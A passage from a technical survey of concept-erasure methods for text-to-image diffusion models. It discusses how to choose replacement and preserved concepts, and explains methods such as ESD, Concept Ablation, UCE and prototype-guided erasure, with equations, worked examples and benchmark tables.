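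Thakral, Glaser and colleagues (2025) report a contrary result in *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models*. They erased the Welsh springer spaniel with an existing method, Concept Ablation, once using "dog" as the replacement and once using "English springer". The sibling breed improved the erasure but lowered accuracy on the five most similar breeds from 66.7% to 61.4%. This test covers one breed and one method, so it doesn't overturn the larger comparisons, but it does show how hard it is to separate synonyms from neighbours. Bui and colleagues accept a suggested synonym if the classifier has the original concept among its top five guesses for more than half of the pictures. At 72.5%, "welsh springer spaniel" counts as a synonym of "English springer", whereas Thakral and colleagues treat the two breeds as neighbours and want to keep one when the other is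 erased.

The choice of replacement also seems to matter more for some concepts than for others. Zhang and colleagues copied cross-attention layers one at a time from an edited model into the original to see which layers produced the erasure. A few layers accounted for most of the effect for "corgi", while the effect for "dog" was spread over many layers and the result depended more on the replacement. Across 100 objects, more of the concept tended to remain when the effect was spread over more layers (a moderate correlation of 0.40). If that pattern extends to violence, which takes many more forms than a dog does, a developer will probably need to try several replacements.

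### Who picks the replacement

A person can pick replacements for a handful of concepts, but Bui and colleagues wanted a method that could handle long lists. Theirs searches a vocabulary during training for the replacement that maximises

$$\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e) - \epsilon_{\theta}(c_r)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_r) - \epsilon_{\theta}(c_r)\rVert^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is large when the replacement differs from what the edited model now produces for the erased concept, which rules out synonyms. The second is large when the edit has disturbed the replacement itself, which is a sign that it lies close to the erased concept. Training then alternates between finding such a replacement and adjusting the weights to reduce both terms. The search can also blend several words into one replacement.

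The search can only find what is in its vocabulary. When Bui and colleagues asked ChatGPT for 100 objects similar to the erased one but distinct from it, the list for "church" included "chapel", "altar room" and "shrine". By their own test "chapel" is a synonym, since the classifier had "church" among its top five guesses for every picture of a chapel. Erased objects were missing from the classifier's top five guesses in only 42% of pictures with the ChatGPT lists, against 93% with object names from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A language model's lists therefore need checking. For painters' styles, however, ChatGPT's suggestions worked about as well for erasure as a list of common English words and preserved other styles better.

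For "nudity", the search chose "model", "drawing" and "toy" at different points. These are close enough to nudity to limit the damage, and the text encoder associates them more with feet than with breasts and genitalia. But nobody checked them against a written definition. Artists' models often pose nude, and many drawings show nude people. The search selects replacements at a useful distance from the erased concept, but nothing in the formula requires them to be harmless.

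Zhang and colleagues chose much more specific replacements for nudity and sexual content: "a gardener in overalls and long sleeves" and "a gardener planting flowers in a public park". They reason that a replacement should keep the person, the activity and the scene, and change only the sensitive attribute. An empty prompt doesn't mention a person, so an edit that follows it may remove the person along with the nudity. They warn that replacements very distant from the original concept can lose the character's features and produce confused images.

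They used SPEED, a method that recalculates weights directly, to compare the gardeners with an empty prompt and with "a person wearing clothes". On the I2P prompts, the detector NudeNet found 647 exposed body parts in the unedited model's pictures, 265 after the edit with the empty prompt, 75 with the clothed person and 15 with the gardeners. Armpits, bellies and feet account for 27 of the 60 detections by which the last two differ, and overalls with long sleeves naturally cover most of those. A developer who wants to keep pictures of swimmers may therefore prefer the vaguer clothed person. That replacement also left the model better at ordinary pictures, with an FID (a measure of how far generated images differ from real ones, where lower is better) of 25.8, against 31.6 for the gardeners.

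A replacement can also create a new problem. Zhang and colleagues replaced Spider-Man with Batman, which makes sense as a test of erasure but would not help a developer worried about copyright. For 100 celebrities, their language model proposed other celebrities as replacements, with Lupita Nyong'o and Danny DeVito each replacing several people. If the purpose is to protect people from having their likeness generated, replacing one person's face with another's only shifts the harm to the second person.

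### Siblings that should stay

A replacement specifies what the erased concept should become, but not what should happen to nearby concepts, which suffer most. Bui and colleagues found that the damage is mostly local. Erasing "English springer", for example, degrades images of other dogs but leaves most unrelated concepts, such as trucks and trombones, intact. The exceptions were "oboe" and "bell cote" (a small shelter for church bells), which the unedited model already drew unreliably and almost any edit made worse. To limit the damage to nearby concepts, several methods include an explicit list of those to preserve.

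SELECT builds this list and chooses the replacement in one procedure, before the edit begins:

1. A language model proposes siblings of the erased concept. They must belong to the same parent category, be about equally specific, and exclude the erased concept, so that nothing could be both. For "cat" the prompt gives "dog", "raccoon" and "wolf" as examples. A filter then drops duplicates, candidates that contain the erased concept's name, and candidates that are themselves due for erasure.
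2. A second language model, BERT, fills in blanks in sentences such as "When thinking about a wolf, people also think about ...". The procedure records how probable BERT finds words associated with the erased concept, which for blood might be "red", "wound" and "stain". It keeps the candidates that evoke these words least.
3. The procedure puts each surviving candidate into prompts that used to contain the erased concept, and measures how natural the new sentences are. The candidate that fits best becomes the replacement.
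4. The next-best candidates become the neighbours that the edit must preserve.

The second and third steps each use a ratio. Write $S(a)$ for the average probability that BERT gives the associated words when the sentence is about candidate $a$, and $\mathrm{PPL}$ for perplexity, which measures how surprising a language model finds a text. Then

$$U(a) = \frac{S(a)}{S(c_e)}, \qquad \mathrm{CoS}(a) = \text{average of } \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(\text{original prompt})}{\mathrm{PPL}(\text{prompt with } a)}$$

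Suppose the associated words have an average probability of 0.10 in sentences about blood and 0.02 in sentences about milk. Milk then has a $U$ of 0.2, where lower is better. If "a glass of milk on the floor" has half the perplexity of the original prompt about blood, it contributes 2 to milk's coherence score, where higher is better.

Both scores come from text alone, so a candidate can pass both and still look like the erased concept in an image. The procedure saves time by not testing any edits, but nobody sees the effect of a poor choice until after the real edit.

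The sets that Zhang and colleagues publish show that the procedure doesn't fully settle where a concept ends. For "cat", the replacement is "dog", and the neighbours to preserve are the raccoon, lion, tiger, bear and wolf. The test of whether the erasure carries over to other names for a cat uses "domestic cat", "house cat" and "feline". But lions and tigers are felines, so a model that erased cats and preserved the neighbours perfectly could still draw a tiger for "feline". The test also includes no Siamese or Persian cats. The language model is sensibly told not to list subtypes as siblings, but no other step collects them, so the procedure neither lists them for removal nor checks whether they have gone.

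Thakral and colleagues choose neighbours by appearance. For every concept in a list, such as all the birds in a dataset, the unedited model generates a set of pictures. CLIP turns each picture into an embedding, and averaging these gives one vector $\bar{f}$ per concept. The method compares the erased concept with every other concept $c$ by cosine similarity:

$$L(c_e, c) = \frac{\langle \bar{f}_{c_e}, \bar{f}_{c}\rangle}{\lVert \bar{f}_{c_e}\rVert\,\lVert \bar{f}_{c}\rVert}$$

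The five most similar concepts form the adjacency set, and training penalises any change in the model's predictions for them. Choosing the set this way requires no knowledge of birds. The protection also seems to extend beyond the set. After such an edit, the model kept more than 75% accuracy on the 100 nearest concepts, only five of which training had protected.

Visual similarity is only one reason to keep a concept, though. For the barn swallow, a blue-backed bird, the five nearest classes are the bank swallow, lazuli bunting, cliff swallow, indigo bunting and cerulean warbler. Three of these are blue songbirds that aren't swallows, while the tree swallow ranks seventh and is left out. That may be the right list for protecting a model's ability to draw blue birds, but a user who asks for swallows would probably choose a different one. Thakral and colleagues support their method with a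 proof that, under certain assumptions, nearest-neighbour classification approaches an ideal classifier as the number of examples grows. This proof is about sorting pictures into classes, so it doesn't establish that the five most similar classes are the ones worth keeping.

Another weakness of embedding distance is that it gives one number for each pair of concepts, although erasing A can harm B more than erasing B harms A. Bui and colleagues often found such differences when they drew their results as a graph, in which each concept is a point and each link records how much erasing one concept harms another. Measuring the links directly avoids this problem but requires a separate edit for every concept in the graph.

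### Subtypes and parents

A hierarchy of concepts can supply the subtypes that a list of siblings leaves out. In *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) build one from the bottom up, starting with the 30 objects, 30 celebrities and four terms for sexual content that they want to erase. They cluster the names by the similarity of their CLIP embeddings and use GPT-4o to name each cluster's parent category, such as "bird" for the jay, macaw and bald eagle. The method then erases the concepts in each cluster together while protecting the parent, because erasing enough individual birds or celebrities can leave a model unable to draw any bird or person.

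The language model's answers are mostly reasonable but inconsistent. The giant panda and the killer whale come under "mammal", while the dalmatian comes under "dog" and the Persian cat under "cat". The space shuttle's parent is "airplane", which is technically doubtful. How general the parent is matters because the parent marks where the erasure should stop. With "dog" as the dalmatian's parent, the edit explicitly protects dogs in general, whereas "mammal" would be a much looser instruction. A concept can also have several parents. In a further experiment, Tu and colleagues group celebrities by combinations of gender, occupation and skin colour, and find that the model then preserves the parent categories somewhat better.

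For "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual", the parent is an empty prompt. The human body is an obvious candidate for protection when nudity is erased, but an empty parent doesn't specify that the edit should preserve it. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may work less well where concepts share little with a common parent. Abstract concepts are likely to be among the hard cases. Violence, for example, might come under "crime", "conflict" or "human behaviour", and each parent would protect different pictures.

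Other methods use graphs, where a concept doesn't have to belong to a single branch. Zhang and colleagues describe one, GrOCE, as combining a dynamic graph of concepts with adaptive clusters of erased concepts. Such a cluster can include related terms that a single word would miss. Someone still has to decide how close a term must be to join the cluster, and for a contested concept that decision raises the same dispute as before.

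All of these structures can miss concepts that are related only by name. A baseball bat is not a subtype of the animal, so a hierarchy of animals would leave it out. SELECT's filter would also exclude it from the neighbours to preserve, because "baseball bat" contains the erased name. An edit to the word "bat" could therefore affect baseball pictures that no list covers. Thakral and colleagues observed something similar after erasing the blanket flower with two older methods. The prompt "Black-eyed Susan flower" produced a girl with a black eye, and "Sweet William flower" produced a man named William. After bird erasures, "cliff swallow" and "tree swallow" produced cliffs and trees. The edits had damaged the meaning of the whole name, and the model used the meanings of the separate words instead.

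### Things that merely appear alongside

Some concepts need protection because they often appear alongside the erased concept, even though they are neither its subtypes nor its siblings. Knives, for example, appear in many pictures of attacks but are mostly used for ordinary tasks such as cutting vegetables. If every example of violence includes a knife and nothing on the preservation list does, the edit can reduce its error by removing knives.

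SELECT also collects companions, but uses them to reject replacements that would bring the erased concept back to mind. For blood, this matters because Zhang and colleagues found that a prompt full of associated words like "red", "wound" and "stain" can produce blood-like patterns even after the edit. But a user may also want red dresses and wine stains, which are harmless. The same list of words could therefore help a developer predict where the concept might return and start deciding what to protect. You can't tell from an association score which role a word should have. If a developer adopted the injury definition of violence, "wound" belongs with the erased concept, but under the attack definition it may be only a companion.

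Another approach is to protect whatever surrounds the concept in the picture. Tu and colleagues use a segmentation program to outline the erased object in each training image. The edit reduces the model's attention to the object inside the outline, and ordinary training continues outside it, so the model should still draw the branch under an erased macaw. In a simplified version of the method, leaving out this ordinary training lowered accuracy on the retained objects and celebrities from 67.8% to 60.5%. The program's outline determines where the concept ends, so the method depends on the concept having an outline, as a macaw does. In a picture of a threat, the outline might include the gun, both people or the whole room, and any people inside it would not be protected.

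Even a body part can be a companion. Bui and colleagues count it as an advantage that their nudity edit, which removed breasts and genitalia, left more feet in the pictures than other methods did. A tester who uses all of NudeNet's categories would count those feet as failures. Before the edit, the developer should therefore write both the list of companions and the definition that the tester will apply, and make sure they agree.

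### Applying the choices to the attack definition

Take the developer whose users send one another menacing pictures. The attack definition requires an aimed weapon, a blow or restraint, together with a visible target and no consent. The boundary can come directly from these conditions:

1. **List the subtypes.** Each of the three acts needs varied examples: guns, knives and axes for the aimed weapon, punches and kicks for the blow, ropes and headlocks for restraint. Drawings count the same as photographs, so the cartoon pirate with the axe goes on the list.
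2. **Find siblings by changing one condition at a time.** Take away the target and an aimed weapon becomes an archer at a practice range. Add consent and the blow becomes a boxing match. Take away the act and two people are merely shouting at each other. All three should stay, and they are the cases that a careless edit is most likely to damage.
3. **List the companions.** A language model can suggest what often appears in pictures of attacks, such as alleys, masks, police uniforms and kitchen knives. A person then keeps everything that can appear in a picture without making it an attack.
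4. **Choose a replacement for each subtype.** It should keep the people and the setting and change the act. The robber becomes a customer paying the cashier, and the pirate and the sailor haul on a rope together. The developer applies the written definition to each replacement, to make sure that it isn't another attack.
5. **Try the lists on the unedited model.** If the model can't draw an archer now, a bad archer after the edit will prove little. If the instrument flags the archer as violent, the developer has to correct the instrument before using it to judge anything.
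6. **Hold some entries back.** The edit might train on guns and punches, with the boxing match on its preservation list, while the headlock and the archer wait for the test. If the headlock survives the edit, the erasure has covered only the listed examples. If the archer disappears, it has gone past the boundary.

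## Erasing a concept from an image generator

After settling the boundary and the replacements, the developer has to choose a method. Methods for image generators differ in the input they take in place of the written definition, and each removes whatever that input captures.

Three methods from 2023 set the pattern for much of the later work. Newer methods usually outperform them, but researchers still use them as baselines. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (October 2026), for example, includes all three.

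### Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, wanted a method that needed only a short description of the concept and no pictures. They began with probabilities. Write $P(x)$ for the probability that the original model generates picture $x$, and $P(c_e \mid x)$ for the probability that $x$ shows the erased concept $c_e$. The edited model's distribution $P'$ should make a picture rarer the more clearly it shows the concept:

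$$P'(x) \propto \frac{P(x)}{P(c_e \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose two pictures were equally likely before the edit, and they show the concept with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. At $\eta = 1$, the first becomes one-ninth as likely as the second.

Bayes' rule gives $P(c_e \mid x) = P(x \mid c_e)P(c_e)/P(x)$. The next step is to take logarithms and then the gradient with respect to $x$, which is the direction in which to change a picture to make it more probable. $P(c_e)$ is the same for every picture, so it drops out:

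$$\nabla \log P'(x) = \nabla \log P(x) - \eta\,\big(\nabla \log P(x \mid c_e) - \nabla \log P(x)\big)$$

A diffusion model's noise prediction estimates this kind of gradient, up to a scaling factor. Putting noise predictions in place of the gradients gives the training target:

$$\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, c_e) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta}(z_t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t, c_e) - \epsilon_{\theta}(z_t)\big]$$

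The right-hand side is classifier-free guidance with a negative scale. In the earlier guidance example, one component of the prediction was 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, so at $\eta = 1$ the edited model learns to predict 0.1. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes the training loss as the average squared difference between the two sides of the equation.

The method usually called ESD trains the model using a frozen copy of the original. In each update, the model being edited partly generates a picture from the word "nudity", and the frozen copy predicts the noise with and without that word. Training then adjusts the trainable weights so that the edited model's prediction moves towards a target computed from those two predictions. The edit takes 1,000 such updates. ESD therefore defines a concept as the difference that a short phrase makes to the original model's predictions.

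The effect of an edit also depends on which layers it changes. Editing only the cross-attention layers mostly affects prompts that name the concept. When Gandikota and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style this way, other painters' styles barely changed, whereas editing the other layers also removed traces of Van Gogh from them. This wider effect is useful for removing nudity, because many prompts that produce it never mention it. On the I2P prompts, the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts, and the version edited outside the cross-attention layers produced 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained for 150,000 GPU-hours on filtered images, still produced 417.

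Raising the strength $\eta$ removes more nudity but also makes pictures of ordinary objects harder for a classifier to recognize. At $\eta = 1$, the edit removed 83% of the nudity cases and lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary objects by 7%. At $\eta = 10$, it removed 92% and lowered the accuracy by 34%.

Some objects were only partly erased. After "church" was erased, the classifier still recognised a church in 54.2% of the pictures that should have shown one, down from 73.8%. The edit had mainly removed the crosses. Similarly, parachutes lost their ribbed texture but stayed in the picture. A plausible explanation is that the word "church" changes the prediction most where there is a cross, so subtracting that change removes the cross and leaves the building. In the same way, erasing "violence" could remove the blood from a picture of a fight without removing the fight.

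### Concept Ablation

ESD doesn't specify what should appear in place of the erased concept. Concept Ablation does. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, asked that the pictures the edited model makes for the erased concept follow the same distribution as the original model's pictures for a replacement. They measured the gap by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

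$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta}(x_{0 \ldots T} \mid c_r)\,\Vert\,p_{\theta'}(x_{0 \ldots T} \mid c_e)\big)$$

The subscript $0 \ldots T$ covers the finished picture and all its noisy versions. The divergence splits into one term for each denoising step. At each step, both models sample from normal distributions of the same width, so the term depends only on the distance between their centres, which the noise predictions determine. The divergence therefore reduces to a weighted sum of squared differences between $\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t, c_r)$ and $\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, c_e)$, which is the replacement formula from the discussion of what the model should produce instead.

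To remove Grumpy Cat, an internet celebrity with a permanent scowl, Kumari and colleagues used ChatGPT to write 200 prompts about cats and generated 1,000 pictures from them. They then changed "cat" to "Grumpy Cat" in each prompt and trained the model to make the same prediction for the new prompt as for the old one. They also continued ordinary training on the cat pictures, because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat" and the edit could otherwise have worsened the model's pictures of cats in general. The process takes about five minutes per concept. Training the model to do badly on pictures of the erased concept, a more obvious approach, produced increasingly noisy images and worsened the model's pictures of similar characters.

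This method represents a concept as a set of prompts, each paired with a harmless counterpart. A set of prompts fits a written definition better than a single word does. A developer using the attack definition of violence could pair prompts for each listed subtype with prompts for its chosen replacement.

But the edit removes the concept only for prompts close to the ones in the set. After Kumari and colleagues removed Van Gogh, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his picture. Monet's style also deteriorated slightly. They could remove the painting by adding its title to the set, which is workable for a painter whose works are catalogued. They also tried training on pictures of the erased concept instead of pictures of the replacement, which the standard version uses. This removed famous paintings without needing their titles, but it worked less well for characters such as Grumpy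 Cat.

### Unified Concept Editing

ESD and Concept Ablation both train the model in many small steps. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced the training with a calculation that takes less than a minute. It works on the cross-attention matrices that turn text embeddings into keys and values. Write $W_0$ for one of these matrices before the edit and $W$ for the same matrix afterwards. The developer supplies a set $E$ of embeddings to erase, each with a replacement $c_r$, and a set $P$ of embeddings to preserve. The new matrix should minimise

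$$\sum_{c \in E} \lVert Wc - W_0 c_r\rVert^2 + \sum_{c \in P} \lVert Wc - W_0 c\rVert^2$$

This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a line to points. Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero and collecting the terms that contain $W$ gives the answer in one step:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{c \in E} W_0 c_r c^{\top} + \sum_{c \in P} W_0 c\,c^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{c \in E} c\,c^{\top} + \sum_{c \in P} c\,c^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

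The second bracket has an inverse only if the listed embeddings span the whole embedding space, which has hundreds of dimensions. Later versions therefore add a third term that keeps the whole matrix near its old value, and *Empty SPACE* (2026) notes that this term guarantees the inverse exists.

Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, takes a concept to be the embedding of a phrase. To remove an artist's style, Gandikota and colleagues map the artist's name to "art", and to tone down nudity they map the word to an empty prompt. Because the edit reaches only the path from the text into the picture, it does less about nudity that no prompt mentions. On the I2P prompts it cut detected nudity by 49%, against 64% for ESD in the same comparison. (The ESD paper had reported 83% for its own method on those prompts, so neither figure is exact.)

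UCE did much better on ordinary objects. Accuracy on churches fell to 8.4%, compared with 54.2% under ESD, while average accuracy on the nine other objects in the test stayed at about its original level. However, few of those objects have much in common, since they include a fish, a chainsaw and a French horn.

### A worked example of overlap

A small example shows what happens when concepts have something in common. Suppose embeddings have two dimensions and the matrix starts as the identity, which leaves every vector unchanged. The edit should send the erased concept, $(1, 0)$, to zero. The list of concepts to preserve includes $(0, 1)$ but not $(0.8, 0.6)$, a neighbour of the erased concept.

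With these inputs, the formula gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The edit sends the erased concept to zero and leaves the preserved one unchanged, exactly as requested. But it also moves the neighbour to $(0, 0.6)$, which removes everything the neighbour shared with the erased concept.

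The natural remedy is to put the neighbour on the list as well. This adds its products, $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$ and $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, to both brackets:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 1.36 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1.64 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 1.36 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.32 & 0.24 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The three concepts now come out as follows:

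| Concept | Before the edit | Neighbour not listed | Neighbour listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.32, 0) |
| Preserved | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.24, 1) |
| Neighbour | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.6) |

Listing the neighbouring concept as one to preserve restores only half of what it had lost. The erased concept also returns at 0.32 of its original strength, and the concept that the erasure had not affected now shows a slight trace of something it did not originally contain.

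No better matrix exists for this request, because the neighbour is 0.8 of the erased concept plus 0.6 of the preserved one, and a matrix's output for a sum is the sum of its outputs for the parts. If it sends the erased concept to zero, it also removes that 0.8 from the neighbour. The formula can only distribute the error. Making the erasure term count ten times as much would cut the erased concept's output to about 0.04, but the neighbour's first number would drop from 0.4 to about 0.24. Developers use such weights. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* runs UCE with equal weights for erasing and preserving, and a successor, RECE, with a preservation weight of one tenth.

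Real embeddings have far more dimensions, which leaves more room to separate concepts, but erasing one concept still conflicts with preserving others. *Beyond Text Prompts* used UCE to erase the tench, a freshwater fish, and then asked for other animals. The share of goldfish prompts that still produced a goldfish fell from 98% to 60%, while the share for dolphins fell only from 100% to 91%. Gandikota and colleagues also reached a limit when they erased increasing numbers of artists from a list of 1,000 and preserved the rest. Picture quality hardly changed with up to 100 artists erased, but at 500, FID rose from about 15 to 72 and the pictures no longer matched their prompts well.

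Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, try to remove only the part of a concept that its neighbours don't share. Their method, CARE, leaves the weights alone and changes the cross-attention values while the model runs. An earlier method, AdaVD, subtracts everything that lies along the erased concept's direction $t$. CARE first records the directions of some concepts to keep, as the rows of a matrix $B$ with $M$ rows, and subtracts along an adjusted direction:

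$$d = \Big(\tfrac{1}{M} B^{\top}B + \gamma I\Big)^{-1} t$$

The inverse shrinks the part of $t$ that overlaps with the kept concepts, which protects them. This protection gets stronger as $\gamma$ gets smaller, and is negligible when $\gamma$ is large.

Upman and colleagues' method erased Snoopy slightly better than AdaVD and did less damage to Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob, Pikachu and ordinary dogs. When it erased Snoopy and Mickey together, it again did less damage to the neighbouring concepts, but more of Mickey survived than with AdaVD. The method depends on the erased concept having some part that no combination of the kept concepts can reproduce. The erased concept in the two-dimensional example has no such part, because $(0, 1)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$ span the whole plane. An abstract concept with many neighbours may have a smaller part of this kind than a cartoon dog does.

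### Why one signal fails for a broad concept

Overlap concerns what lies outside the erased concept. A broad concept causes a further difficulty because of the variety inside it. Suppose bloodshed, gunfights and riots lie in three perpendicular directions, so that bloodshed is $(1, 0, 0)$. If a method represents violence by a single direction, the fairest choice is the average, which points along $(1, 1, 1)$. Removing everything along that direction from a picture of bloodshed leaves

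$$(1, 0, 0) - \tfrac{1}{3}(1, 1, 1) = \big(\tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}\big)$$

Two thirds of the bloodshed remains. With sixteen perpendicular forms of violence, fifteen sixteenths of each would remain. Subtracting three times as much would remove the bloodshed completely, but the result, $(0, -1, -1)$, would push the picture strongly away from gunfights and riots it never contained, which must change something else in the picture.

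Actual forms of violence overlap, so an average direction works better than this. But a word's embedding isn't an evenly weighted average of these forms. If "violence" appeared mostly in captions of bloody pictures, its direction will be skewed towards blood, which would explain why Cai and colleagues found that earlier methods removed bloodshed but left gunfights and riots.

### Prototype-guided erasure

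In March 2026 Cai and colleagues proposed representing a broad concept by several directions, which they call prototypes, and using whichever one fits the prompt. The method has six steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts with and without the concept, like those for the couple in the dressing room. Generate pictures from both, with the same random starting noise for both halves of a pair, so that the pictures differ in little besides the concept.
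2. Subtract the CLIP embedding of each picture without the concept from that of each picture with it. Four pictures on each side give 16 differences per pair, or 6,400 for the 400 pairs behind a broad concept.
3. Sort the differences into clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points. The average of each cluster is a prototype. For violence, one cluster might hold the differences that blood makes and another those that a rioting crowd makes.
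4. Translate each prototype into text, because the generator takes its instructions from text embeddings. The method learns a string of artificial word embeddings, adjusting them 2,000 times until CLIP's text encoder gives the string an embedding that points as nearly as possible in the prototype's direction. The result works as a prompt but needn't correspond to any English words.
5. When a user enters a prompt, find the learned prompt most similar to it. If the similarity is below a threshold, generate the picture normally.
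6. Otherwise, steer the picture away from that one prototype.

Writing $p$ for the chosen prototype's learned prompt and $\beta$ for the strength of the push, the last step changes the prediction to

$$\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t) + \alpha\,\big(\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta}(z_t)\big) - \beta\,\big(\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t, p) - \epsilon_{\theta}(z_t)\big)$$

The first two terms are ordinary guidance towards the user's prompt $c$. The third is the same kind of negative guidance that ESD trains into the weights, but it applies only while the model runs and only when the threshold condition is met. Anyone who has the weights can leave this term out. Because the method picks a single prototype, if a prompt describes a riot that turns into a shoot-out, the method will steer the image away from only one of the two.

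Cai and colleagues use 16 prototypes for each broad concept, 2 for a character such as Snoopy, and 1 for a painter's style. They tested the number on two of the I2P categories, sexual and shocking content, doubling it from 1 up to 128. As the number rose to 16, a detector flagged fewer pictures, but the pictures matched their prompts less well. With 32 or more, the match largely recovered and the erasure stayed about as strong. They recommend around 16, though from their description 32 seems at least as good. They didn't test violence, so using 16 prototypes for it is a guess based on other concepts.

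### What the prototypes achieved

The main test used the I2P prompts and the Q16 classifier. The table compares the prototypes with ESD, with RECE, and with TRCE, a 2025 method that trains the model against harmful concepts. It gives the share of pictures that Q16 flagged:

| I2P category | Unedited | ESD | RECE | TRCE | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 21.2% | 3.5% | 4.3% | 7.8% | 3.8% |
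| Harassment | 19.7% | 6.4% | 6.1% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Illegal activity | 19.4% | 16.7% | 6.1% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| Self-harm | 35.5% | 11.1% | 8.5% | 5.0% | 3.8% |
| Sexual content | 54.5% | 16.4% | 8.6% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Shocking images | 42.1% | 16.1% | 9.7% | 8.2% | 10.1% |
| Violence | 40.1% | 6.3% | 14.2% | 6.2% | 5.8% |
| Overall | 35.6% | 12.2% | 8.5% | 5.7% | 5.2% |

The prototypes had the best overall figure, but TRCE was only half a percentage point behind. TRCE did better than the prototypes on illegal activity and shocking images and equally well on sexual content. RECE also did better than the prototypes on shocking images and equally well on harassment, and ESD did slightly better on hate.

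The row for violence is awkward for the argument about single signals, because ESD works from one prompt and still got down to 6.3%. Q16 doesn't record which form of violence it found, so the figures can't show whether the prototypes removed riots and gunfights that ESD left. The evidence for that comes from sample pictures. Cai and colleagues also took the ESD and RECE figures from the TRCE paper, so small differences between columns mean little. (How far to trust detectors such as Q16 is a matter for the discussion of testing.)

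The prototypes did change other pictures. In a separate comparison, their FID was 45.1, which was worse than ESD (33.3) and RECE (37.6) but better than TRCE (48.7). When the erased concept was a painter's style, however, the prototypes left other styles closer to the original than any competing method did, but several older methods altered the erased style more.

Cai and colleagues looked for the vocabulary words closest to each prototype, which gives some idea of how the method had defined each concept. For violence they found expected words, such as riots, blood and robbers, but also stadiums, cheerleaders, Muay Thai, policemen, bartenders and waitresses. Five of the 16 prototypes for illegal activity were about graffiti and murals, and some of those for harassment were closest to words like "laughter" and "joyful". The similarities are low, mostly between 0.1 and 0.2, so any single word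 is weak evidence.

Still, the list suggests where the method could erase too much. Under the attack definition, boxing should stay, yet a prompt for a Muay Thai bout might well select the martial-arts prototype, which would remove the fight from the image. Only the threshold prevents this, and it measures similarity without accounting for whether the fighters consented. Before using the method, a developer could list the nearest words in the same way, discard prototypes that fall outside the written definition, and rewrite the prompt pairs that produced them.

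Preparation also takes longer than the comparison of running times suggests. The comparison lists 5.7 seconds for setting up the erasure and about one second for each picture. At that speed, the 3,200 pictures needed for 400 pairs would take nearly an hour.

### Defining the concept with pictures as well as words

The prototypes begin as differences between pictures, but the method turns them back into text before using them. Two other methods from 2026 use pictures in the training itself.

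*Beyond Text Prompts* proposes TICoE, which describes a concept with a bank of phrases and a set of reference pictures. For "church", GPT-5 supplies phrases such as "gothic church", "ancient stone church" and "church tower". Each training step takes a random weighted average of the phrases' embeddings, with non-negative weights that add up to one, so the result always lies between them. The model also generates 200 reference pictures of the concept, and each training step uses one of them at several sizes to help separate the object from its surroundings. TICoE has the same training target as ESD but describes the concept in a new way.

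After erasing "gun", TICoE produced no guns from ordinary prompts, compared with 2% for ESD and 8% for UCE. It also kept 92% of cameras, which are shaped and held similarly, while ESD kept 68%. Co-Erasing, an earlier method that also uses reference pictures, kept only 40%, so such pictures can make the damage worse if a method doesn't separate guns from similar-looking objects.

Another comparison gave every method the same bank of phrases. With it, UCE left guns in only 2% of pictures, but its preservation score dropped to 40%. With a single phrase, it had kept 87% of cameras. This is what we would expect from the two-dimensional example, because each extra phrase for "gun" adds another direction to erase, and some of those directions also help represent cameras. A longer list of subtypes therefore makes some methods erase the target more thoroughly but also do more damage to other concepts.

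In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a concept entirely by pairs of pictures. Each pair contains a picture that shows the concept and the same picture after an editing program has removed the concept. For nudity, they made 109 pairs by painting suitable clothing onto the body and restoring every pixel outside the painted area. For Van Gogh's style, they paired each of 100 pictures with ten realistic versions. For Taylor Swift, they replaced her face in 50 pictures with that of an invented person.

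They then worked out which noise prediction would lead from the first picture to the second. Write $z$ for the latent of the picture with the concept and $z'$ for the latent of its edited twin. Adding noise $\epsilon$ to the first gives $z_t = a_t z + s_t \epsilon$, where $a_t$ and $s_t$ are the amounts of picture and noise at step $t$. The model's guess at the clean picture is $z_t$ minus $s_t$ times its predicted noise, all divided by $a_t$. Setting that guess equal to $z'$ and solving for the prediction gives

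$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \frac{z_t - a_t z'}{s_t} = \epsilon + \frac{a_t}{s_t}\,(z - z')$$

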